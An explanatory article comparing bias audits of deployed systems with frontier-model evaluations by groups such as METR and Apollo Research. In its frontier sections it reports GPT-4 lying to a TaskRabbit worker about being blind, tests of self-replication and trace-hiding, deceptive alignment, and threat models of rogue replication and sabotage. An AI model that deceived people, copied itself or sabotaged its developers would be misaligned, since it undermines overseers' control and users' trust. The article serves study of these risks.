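# Algorithmic bias auditing and frontier AI evaluation: two audit traditions compared

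## What are the two traditions, and what does each call an audit?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, by people independent of its development, so that others can rely on the result. Two groups now do this kind of work. The older one tests systems already in use, such as recruitment software and facial recognition, for bias and other harms to the people they affect. It grew out of discrimination research and civil-rights advocacy, and it includes the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning nonprofit, and the consultancy ORCAA. The younger group tests the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, for abilities or tendencies that could lead to a catastrophe. It came out of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and its best-known organisations are METR and Apollo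 Research.

We call the first group "accountability auditors" and the second "frontier evaluators." Both work mostly outside the companies whose systems they test, and both have called some of their work audits. They start from different ideas of harm, which leads to differences in their methods, their clients and funders, the access companies give them, the laws behind their work and the effect of their findings. The two groups seldom work together.

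### Audits, evaluations, parties and access

The model for an audit comes from older industries. For example, an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules and gives an opinion that investors use. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) notes that finance, health care and food safety all have similar routines, while auditing AI is fairly new.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which is narrower than an audit. A developer might run one for its own use and find that a model fails nine times in ten to write working attack code. The test becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares the result with a limit the company has promised to respect and reports whether the company has kept its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming a particular claim,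 such as how much computing power went into training a model, and uses assessment to cover evaluation, verification or both. It defines an audit as a systematic kind of assessment that gives others assurance about a claim or a standard. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) instead treats evaluating a system as one of five categories of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance.

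Who does the audit matters as much as what it covers. In a first-party audit the developer examines itself, in a second-party audit a contractor or customer does so, and in a third-party audit an outsider with no contractual tie does. Birhane and colleagues use a simpler split, in which any contract with the target makes an auditor internal, even where a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act calls that auditor independent. An internal auditor gets access, but the company has usually chosen and paid for the audit. An external auditor can pick any target, but struggles to get information and may face retaliation.

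Frontier evaluators use "third-party" more loosely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence and to have deep access to confidential material, and they note that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it ran its early tests under non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements would make it an internal auditor under the definitions used by Birhane and colleagues, though most people at METR would probably not describe themselves that way.

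Auditors can have different degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, they see only what goes in and what comes out. With white-box access, they also see the internals: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data and the traces of its reasoning. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which introduces a joint paper of the same name, argues for white-box access on the ground that an auditor should know why a model behaves as it does before calling it safe. Some arrangements fall in between, such as permission to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

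### From matched applicants to algorithmic audits

The first tradition has a source besides accountancy. From the 1960s and 1970s, civil-rights groups and social scientists in the United States sent pairs of testers to the same landlord or employer, with similar incomes and stories but different races. If the landlord told the white tester that the flat was free and the Black tester that it was taken, the pair had evidence of discrimination without needing to know what the landlord was thinking. Social scientists call this an audit study. In a well-known version published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used invented résumés instead of testers, sending about 5,000 in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, and résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names.

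The audit study suits algorithms because it needs no cooperation from whoever makes the decision, and outsiders cannot inspect how a company's ranking or pricing software makes its decisions. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and three colleagues proposed using audit studies on internet platforms, with invented user accounts in place of invented applicants. Birhane and colleagues partly confirm this lineage. They report that papers auditing platforms cite social science and critical race studies as inspiration, whereas auditors inside companies borrow from finance, aerospace and medical devices.

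Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 because face-detection software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She was then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. Two years later, she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis products that became the tradition's most famous audit. The League combines testing with campaigning, and it has run petitions, testified in Congress and staged public events about face recognition in airports.

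ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) instead examines algorithms for clients, among them the states of Illinois and Colorado and the city of Amsterdam. Its founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a popular book on the damage done by scoring systems. This tradition therefore soon included both uninvited auditors and auditors working for clients, though the division between them was never strict. In 2021, for example, the League and ORCAA together audited a skin-analysis tool for the cosmetics brand Olay, with the company's cooperation, and found it more accurate on lighter skin.

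Universities produced most of the audits. Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 in interdisciplinary computing conferences and related venues alone.

### From alignment research to model evaluation

The second tradition began as a small project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit headed by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022, ran the project under the name ARC Evals. On its early website, ARC Evals described one main worry, autonomous replication, in which a model could survive on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If such a model also had harmful goals, its developers might be unable to shut it down.

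The team tested for the component skills. It asked a model for an action, carried out the action on a remote machine, gave the model the result and asked for the next action. When an action might do real harm, the staff simulated the outcome. For example, if the model tried to send an email, the message went to a researcher, who replied in the recipient's place. When a model got stuck, the team tested whether simple changes to the instructions would let it continue.

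OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 and published the results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, given a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. Tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server and hiding traces on the current one. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, but it had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

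In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, although people often retell the episode as a scheme the model thought up alone. The model did come up with the lie itself, so the episode is fair evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a stranger to complete a task, but poor evidence that it could plan the operation.

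In September 2023 the project announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became an independent nonprofit called METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It now says it studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measurements are of time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. It has also begun to review companies' own risk reports, and its latest review, of a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, came out on November 5, 2026.

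Frontier AI evaluation got much of its vocabulary from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities. It proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. "Extreme" meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in use. As a rule of thumb, it would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. It kept the word audit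 for an independent outsider's evaluation that informs a judgement about whether training or release is safe, as distinct from a developer's own tests and general research access.

They wrote that existing evaluations already measured gender and racial bias, toxicity and much else, and they wanted to extend that toolbox to larger harms. They excluded harms from models that do an important job incompetently, reasoning that existing tests of accuracy and robustness suit those harms best. This excludes much of what accountability auditors look for, such as a recruitment tool that misjudges one group of applicants.

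Apollo Research started at the end of May 2023 with a focus on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while observed but holds other goals in reserve. A test reveals little about this risk if the model recognises it as a test, which partly explains Apollo's interest in white-box methods. *Announcing Apollo Research* argued that good auditing could give developers several attempts at alignment where they might otherwise have only one, because they would catch a bad system before releasing it. For the UK government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the group built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the user it was working for. Apollo Research (2024) reported that by its first anniversary it had grown to 15 staff and had a contract to build deception tests for the UK's AI Safety Institute.

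### Two definitions of an AI audit

Birhane and colleagues set four conditions for an audit. The assessment must be independent, though a separate team inside the same company can qualify. It must have a concrete target, ideally one tied to a system in real use, though a widely used open-source model can serve as a stand-in. The auditor must compare the system with stated expectations, which can range from broad principles to a numerical legal threshold. The purpose, stated or implied, must be accountability, meaning that the result should contribute to a consequential judgement about the technology. This last condition excludes many academic papers that study fairness in the abstract.

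Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party rigorously checks whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and measures the developer's systems and conduct against the standards that apply. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal covers only companies that develop models within about a year of the state of the art, and mainly models whose weights the company keeps private. It grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

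The two definitions sort the same cases differently.

| Case | Birhane and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test a face-analysis product through its public interface and publish the error rates | An audit, by an external auditor | Not an audit: no confidential access |
| A consultancy tests a recruitment tool for the employer that uses it | An audit, by an internal auditor | Out of scope: the employer does not develop frontier models |
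| A separate team inside a frontier developer checks a model against company policy | An audit, if the separation is real | Not an audit: no third party |
| ARC tests early versions of GPT-4 | Doubtful: no stated standard to meet | Not an audit: limited access and no standard |
| An outside body checks a frontier developer's safety claims in its internal records, under contract | An audit, by an internal auditor | An audit |

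The broader definition has gaps too. It sets no minimum for what an auditor must see, so a weekend of queries and a long inspection both count as audits, and readers can't tell from the word "audit" how far to trust the result. It also leans towards systems already in use. Birhane and colleagues allow audits before release, but a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users whose complaints could prompt one. Brundage and colleagues include such models.

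The narrower definition excludes most of the first tradition's history, including *Gender Shades* and any study built on fake accounts. Brundage and colleagues grant that tests without special access have value, and they expect specialists to examine particular high-risk uses separately. Their four risk categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not named. It could fall under unintended behaviour, which covers errors that harm third parties, but an auditor following the list would have no particular reason to compare error rates between groups. Brundage and colleagues write largely for users, investors, insurers and policymakers who need grounds for confidence in a product, while Birhane and colleagues want somebody to have to answer for what the product does.

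Neither tradition is a single school. Birhane and colleagues survey both Foxglove, a legal nonprofit that brings cases on behalf of content moderators and gig workers, and consultancies whose audits they judge to be subordinate to clients' needs. They also found the word "accountability" in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, although their own definition of an audit depends on it. Frontier evaluators have disagreed about whether they are auditors. In November 2023 Apollo said it aimed to serve as an external auditor. The following May, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and called its tests of them "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Staff of both organisations later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen warned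 that, because of this confusion, lawmakers may require something called auditing or red teaming (testing by simulated attack) and companies may supply it without making their systems any safer.

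## How does a bias audit work?

Most bias audits follow a similar order, which Birhane and colleagues divide into four stages. Auditors work out which harm to look for and who might suffer it, choose a standard, test the system against it, and take the results to people who could act on them. Not every audit includes all four stages. The testing stage has the longest history, going back to the audit studies of landlords and employers.

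### Matched résumés

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe the drawbacks of sending pairs of live testers to employers. Two people always differ in more than race, however carefully researchers match their height, dress and accent. The testers also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that confirm what they expect. Testers are so expensive that a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. Sending résumés from fictitious applicants avoids these problems.

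Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from two job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into stronger and weaker groups. They used Boston résumés for Chicago jobs and vice versa so that their applicants would not look too much like real local job seekers, and changed the schools and employers to local ones. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common among one race than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but which many people did not identify as Black names.

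Bertrand and Mullainathan answered most job advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, which helped them match each call to an applicant.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. A white-sounding name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

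The great strength of the design is that the names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job, that some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work. The design also can't show that any single employer discriminated. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callback, and an employer who called only one applicant, with a white-sounding name, may have picked that applicant by chance.

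When software screens applications, an auditor can send thousands of matched applications to one program and judge whether that program is biased. Researchers now do this with language models that rank résumés.

### Five ways to test a platform

In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents came to use for booking flights on many airlines. Staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company adjusted the ranking in favour of its own flights. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with this case and then describes five ways to examine an internet platform whose owner has no such duty.

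In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers, though a company could show it to experts in confidence. Sandvig and colleagues' deeper objection is that reading the code seldom shows whether an algorithm discriminates. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public about what it did. The code also won't contain a line that rejects applicants who aren't white. Discrimination usually comes from the code and the data together, so researchers have to run the program and look at what it does.

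A user survey, which Sandvig and colleagues call a noninvasive user audit, collects what ordinary users searched for and saw. It breaks no rules and doesn't disturb the platform. But nothing is assigned at random, so if poorer users get worse results, there could be many reasons. People also misremember what they did online and hide what embarrasses them. Software that records pages automatically, with the user's consent, solves the memory problem but not the others.

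In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix this way. Scraping suits information that is already public, but it often breaks a site's terms of service. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues thought it might also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

The sock puppet audit is the method most similar to the résumé experiment. Researchers use programs to pose as users, with invented accounts that differ only in the trait under study. This lets them study traits that real volunteers may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. However, they also feed false data into the platform, which gives its owner stronger grounds for complaint.

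A crowdsourced audit replaces those programs with people, paid or volunteer, who carry out set tasks and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising, largely because a person paid to use a website the way anyone might is unlikely to break the law, while a program doing the same thing might. They called this distinction absurd. In a suit that Sandvig and several colleagues had brought, a federal court ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. This eased the problem, but platforms can still close accounts or sue.

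Most of these designs involve some deception, because a company that knows about a test can behave differently during it. They also waste the time of innocent people. Sandvig and colleagues defend this only when the question is important enough. They cite a cautionary case from 2001, in which a Columbia business school professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming food poisoning, and two dozen owners sued.

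The five designs are still standard. In 2026 a course by the University of Pennsylvania's human-computer interaction group taught them alongside Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google, in which a search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than a search for a white-sounding one to bring up an ad hinting at an arrest record. But auditors of platforms have concentrated on a few large sites, on the United States and on English, and have often reduced race and gender to a few simple categories. Their results also age quickly. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later survey that Sandvig co-wrote, lists the constant change in what platforms show among the main difficulties of studying them.

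### *Gender Shades*

A matched-pair test needs no correct answer, because the auditor only has to show that two equally qualified applicants were treated differently. Other audits give a system questions whose answers the auditor already knows and compare its error rates across groups.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a photographed face male or female, which is a different task from recognising whose face it is. They first examined two sets of photographs that researchers commonly used as tests, IJB-A and Adience, and found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a system could mislabel most of them and still score well overall.

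Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, who are public figures and whose photographs are free to use. They picked countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament. To get a wide range of skin tones, they chose three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Three people, including both authors, labelled each face for gender and for skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people of one race vary widely in skin tone and racial categories change between countries and over time.

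In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of faces. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
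| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Two of the products misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

The Face++ column shows most clearly why combinations of skin type and gender matter. The product's error rate for darker skin was 16.5%, but it made very few mistakes on darker-skinned men and failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women. A company that read only the combined figure would look for a fault affecting all dark faces and miss the one affecting darker-skinned women. Across the three products, darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's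 errors.

The make-up of a test set can hide even more. If Microsoft's product kept the same error rate for each group on a set with the proportions of IJB-A, its overall error rate would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether the error pattern arose because the African photographs were worse. Some were, so they repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, and the only people Microsoft misclassified were darker-skinned women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore could not be the whole cause, but the analysis did not show what the cause was. The companies had not described their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru thought that facial shape or styles of dress and hair, rather than skin tone alone, might play a part.

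The study has other limits. The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse for darker skin, the products recognised only two genders, and official portraits are easier to classify than most photographs, so errors in ordinary use were probably higher. The study also measured accuracy rather than harm, which depends on what customers do with a wrong label. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini re-audited the same companies soon afterwards.

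### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors of many systems have no correct answers to check the outputs against. In hiring, for example, nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so auditors usually compare how often the software selects people from each group.

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but has substantially different results for different groups. The impact ratio measures disparate impact by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, from guidelines US federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact. This is a rule of thumb for deciding which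 cases deserve a closer look, and a low ratio does not prove discrimination.

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below four-fifths (0.80).

But these 400 people are a sample of all the applicants the tool might judge, and another 400 would have given a somewhat different figure. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio. The standard error is √(1/42 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200), or about 0.175. The logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.357, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range from −0.699 to −0.015. Converting these limits back into ratios gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.99.

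The interval ends just below 1, so there is some evidence that the tool selects women less often than men. But it contains 0.8 and many values above it, so the evidence that the tool breaks the four-fifths rule is weak. A tool whose true ratio was exactly 0.8 would produce a ratio of 0.70 or lower in about one sample in five. If the tool had selected six more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.63 to 0.78, which would be strong evidence that the tool breaks the rule.

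The callback rates in the résumé experiment give a ratio of 0.67, with a confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.81 if we treat all 4,870 résumés as independent. A racial gap in that study is close to certain, but because the interval extends just above 0.8, even here a lawyer would have a little room to dispute whether the ratio falls below the four-fifths limit.

With large samples, the ratio can mislead in the other direction. If a tool selects 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although it selected 500 fewer women, a gap far too large to be chance. An audit report should therefore give the counts and a confidence interval along with the ratio.

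The ratio can also hide bias against a subgroup, as Buolamwini and Gebru found that averages can. If 100 people from each of four groups apply and a tool selects 30 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women, the ratio is 0.83 both for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The tool passes both tests, even though it selects Black women at only two-thirds the rate of every other group.

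### Asking whom a system could fail

Before any of this, somebody has to decide which groups and outcomes to count. At ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, that decision is the first part of the audit. O'Neil wrote in a statement to the US Senate that an audit there starts with the question "For whom could this fail?"

The company's tool for answering it is the ethical matrix, a grid with a row for each group a system affects and a column for each possible concern. O'Neil and her colleagues describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* and trace the idea to the bioethicist Ben Mepham. They want the affected people to help fill it in, through discussions that need no technical knowledge. For a hiring game, the rows might include applicants, employers and the company that makes the game, and the columns might include wrongful rejection, privacy and cost. The cell for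 disabled applicants and wrongful rejection could then hold the worry that someone with a tremor will score badly on a timed task unrelated to the job. In a paper for the OECD, ORCAA proposes writing each worry as a sentence that begins "It would be a problem if", which gives auditors something to measure.

This method can find harms that no statute lists, including ones that a standard comparison of men and women would miss. The results depend heavily on who takes part, so two teams could fill in the same grid differently. The method only flags problems, and O'Neil and her colleagues leave the repairs to experts in the field.

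To check for discrimination under a particular law, ORCAA uses a procedure it calls Explainable Fairness. The auditor chooses a protected class and an outcome, measures the gap between groups, and asks whether some legitimate factor explains it. If one does, the auditor accounts for that factor and measures the gap again. In the earlier example with 60 men and 42 women, some applicants might hold a relevant professional certificate.

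| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 45 of 100 (45%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Without it | 15 of 100 (15%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

The tool selects men and women with the same qualification equally often, and the whole gap arises because fewer women hold the certificate. That excuses the tool only if the job really needs the certificate. If the employer asks for it out of habit, the requirement itself is the problem. The auditor can't settle this from the selection rates alone and has to know something about the work.

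By August 2026 ORCAA was also selling Pilot, a software platform for the measurement part of an audit, including the yearly bias audits that New York City requires of automated hiring tools. Clients often don't know their applicants' race or gender, so the platform can infer them. This allows audits that would otherwise be impossible, but wrong guesses tend to mix the groups and make gaps between them look smaller than they are. The company still holds that no checklist or automatic process can replace human judgement, because the same algorithm can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

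Joy Buolamwini came to worry that the tables of error rates in audits like her own may not move anyone to act. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), she pairs the statistical audit with what she calls an evocative audit, which uses art to show what a system's failures mean for people. Her best-known example is "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", a spoken poem over footage of commercial products being used. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, the products misclassify Oprah Winfrey, Serena Williams and Michelle Obama.

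An audience understands the poem's examples immediately, while most people would struggle with a confidence interval. The examples are weaker evidence, though, because the artist chose them and three famous faces can't show how often the software fails. The poem could persuade because *Gender Shades* had already reported the error rates.

### An audit with the company's help

Most of the audits so far needed no permission. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes what it calls a cooperative audit, in which the company opens its code to outsiders. In 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University used this approach to examine pymetrics, a startup that screens job applicants with twelve online games. An employer's best staff play the games, and the software learns which patterns of play distinguish them from a larger pool of players. It then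 scores applicants by how closely they resemble those staff.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and ethnicity. The company promises that every model meets the four-fifths rule both when the top 50% of scores pass and when only the top 30% do. It needs both cut-offs because the ratio of groups' pass rates changes with the cut-off, so a tool can treat groups alike near the middle of the scale and unequally near the top. The auditors had to check whether the company kept this promise.

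The auditors had access to pymetrics' source code and internal manuals, the records of seven completed projects and the full data from one. They did not tell the company which tests they would run. The company paid in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw any findings. The auditors could publish anything they found except proprietary code, data and manuals, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They also put the contract and the budget online.

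They found that the code calculated the ratio correctly for all seven groups that US regulators define, and that the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. They then posed as a dishonest client and tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in distorted staff data, but failed each time.

The human side was less secure because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing the model anyway. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that pymetrics filled in missing scores from unfinished games with the median, which could have distorted the bias test because some ethnic groups had more missing scores. The auditors tried other ways of filling them in and got nearly the same ratios.

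Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed, but their contract ruled out challenging the four-fifths rule itself or testing combinations such as Black women, the comparison that had made *Gender Shades* famous. The auditors explain that pymetrics was interested in such combinations but that regulators did not recognise them, and that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard beyond the regulations could have led to a lawsuit. The audit also did not establish whether the games predict job performance, which is a large omission because selecting candidates at random would also pass the four-fifths test.

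The audit was only partly independent. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, although Wilson and colleagues state that these employees did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The separate audit report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits the explanation of model training at the company's request, though the paper contains a cleaned-up version. Even so, readers can see exactly what the auditors agreed not to examine, which is unusual for a company-funded audit.

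*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that such tools can make hiring fairer, but that this is not assured without meaningful standards.

### What the numbers can miss

Some of the harshest critics of bias audits share the audits' aims. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in 2026 in ICLR Blogposts, part of a leading machine-learning conference, makes three related complaints. First, auditors must choose among conflicting measures of fairness, and a client who pays for the audit can influence the choice. Second, the measures describe the algorithm but leave out the unequal society that supplies its data. Third, a good result protects the company, which can point to the report when anyone complains.

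Fairness measures can conflict for purely mathematical reasons. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool selects 50 people from A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 20 from B, of whom 16 are qualified. In both groups, 80% of the people selected are qualified, and 80% of the qualified people are selected. The tool is fair by those two measures, but its impact ratio is 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule. An unqualified person also has a 20% chance of selection in A, against 5% in B. As long as the groups differ in how many people are qualified, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise all of these figures. An auditor who reports only some of them therefore favours some measures of fairness over others, perhaps without noticing.

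The critics would also ask why only 20 people in group B are qualified. If the reason is worse schools, or a definition of "qualified" that copies past hiring, a tool can score well on accuracy while continuing an old injustice, and none of the four figures would reveal it.

The pymetrics audit partly supports the complaint about clients, since the company chose the measure and the contract protected that choice. But regulators had proposed that measure, and the auditors disclosed the restriction. The complaint doesn't apply to audits like *Gender Shades*, where the companies had no say in the method.

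The usual reply is that audits are meant to diagnose bias, not cure it. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published algorithm audits, treats auditing as one diagnostic tool within a wider effort. Even *Fairness Audits as Theater* concedes that audits are incomplete rather than useless. Its remedies include giving affected people a say in design and a right to challenge decisions, but also numerical limits that depend on measurement, such as requiring a written justification before a company deploys a system whose false-positive rate is more than 20% higher for one group.

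A well-chosen measurement can also expose a structural harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. These predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so an audit of how well the software predicted cost would have passed it. The researchers instead compared the scores with the patients' illnesses and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. They could find this only because they had the medical records and questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict.

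Other auditors study the people around the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Birhane and colleagues call these ecosystem audits, and their example is a study of child welfare software whose researchers held workshops with front-line staff and families affected by the software. Families can describe how a risk score affected them, and may bring up harms that no auditor would have thought to count. But workshops can't show how common those harms are, and they don't produce a ratio that can be compared with a legal threshold.

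## How does a dangerous-capability evaluation work?

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually concerns a harm that has never happened, such as a model copying itself onto rented servers and resisting attempts to remove it. Evaluators therefore have no events to count, whereas a bias auditor can count whom a hiring tool rejects in everyday use. Instead, evaluators describe how the harm could come about, test the model for the abilities it would take, and argue from the scores to a claim about risk. A mistake at any step carries through to the claim.

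### From a threat to a claim

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes a route to harm in enough detail to show what an AI would need to be able to do. METR used three when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. In the first, AI automates so much AI research that progress outruns the safeguards. The second is rogue replication, which was ARC Evals' main concern from the start. The third is strategic sabotage, in which a model misleads its developers or spoils their work.

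A threat model lets evaluators stop testing once an AI model fails a necessary step. For example, a model that can't keep a server running can't replicate itself, however good it is at phishing. But evaluators can't test for routes to harm that nobody has thought of.

Next, evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the threat. They can't let a model attack a real bank, so they build problems that need similar skills and run them on isolated computers. For the automation of AI research, METR mostly uses programming and machine-learning problems. One involves repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a skilled person about nine minutes. Another involves making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. A computer can score both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) acknowledges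 that real work rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people, scarce resources and changing conditions. A model may therefore do better on the tasks than it would in real work.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators run the model through a scaffold, a program like the one that let GPT-4 run code in ARC's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model on a separate, larger set, six times per task. Keeping the sets apart stops them from tuning the scaffold to the test.

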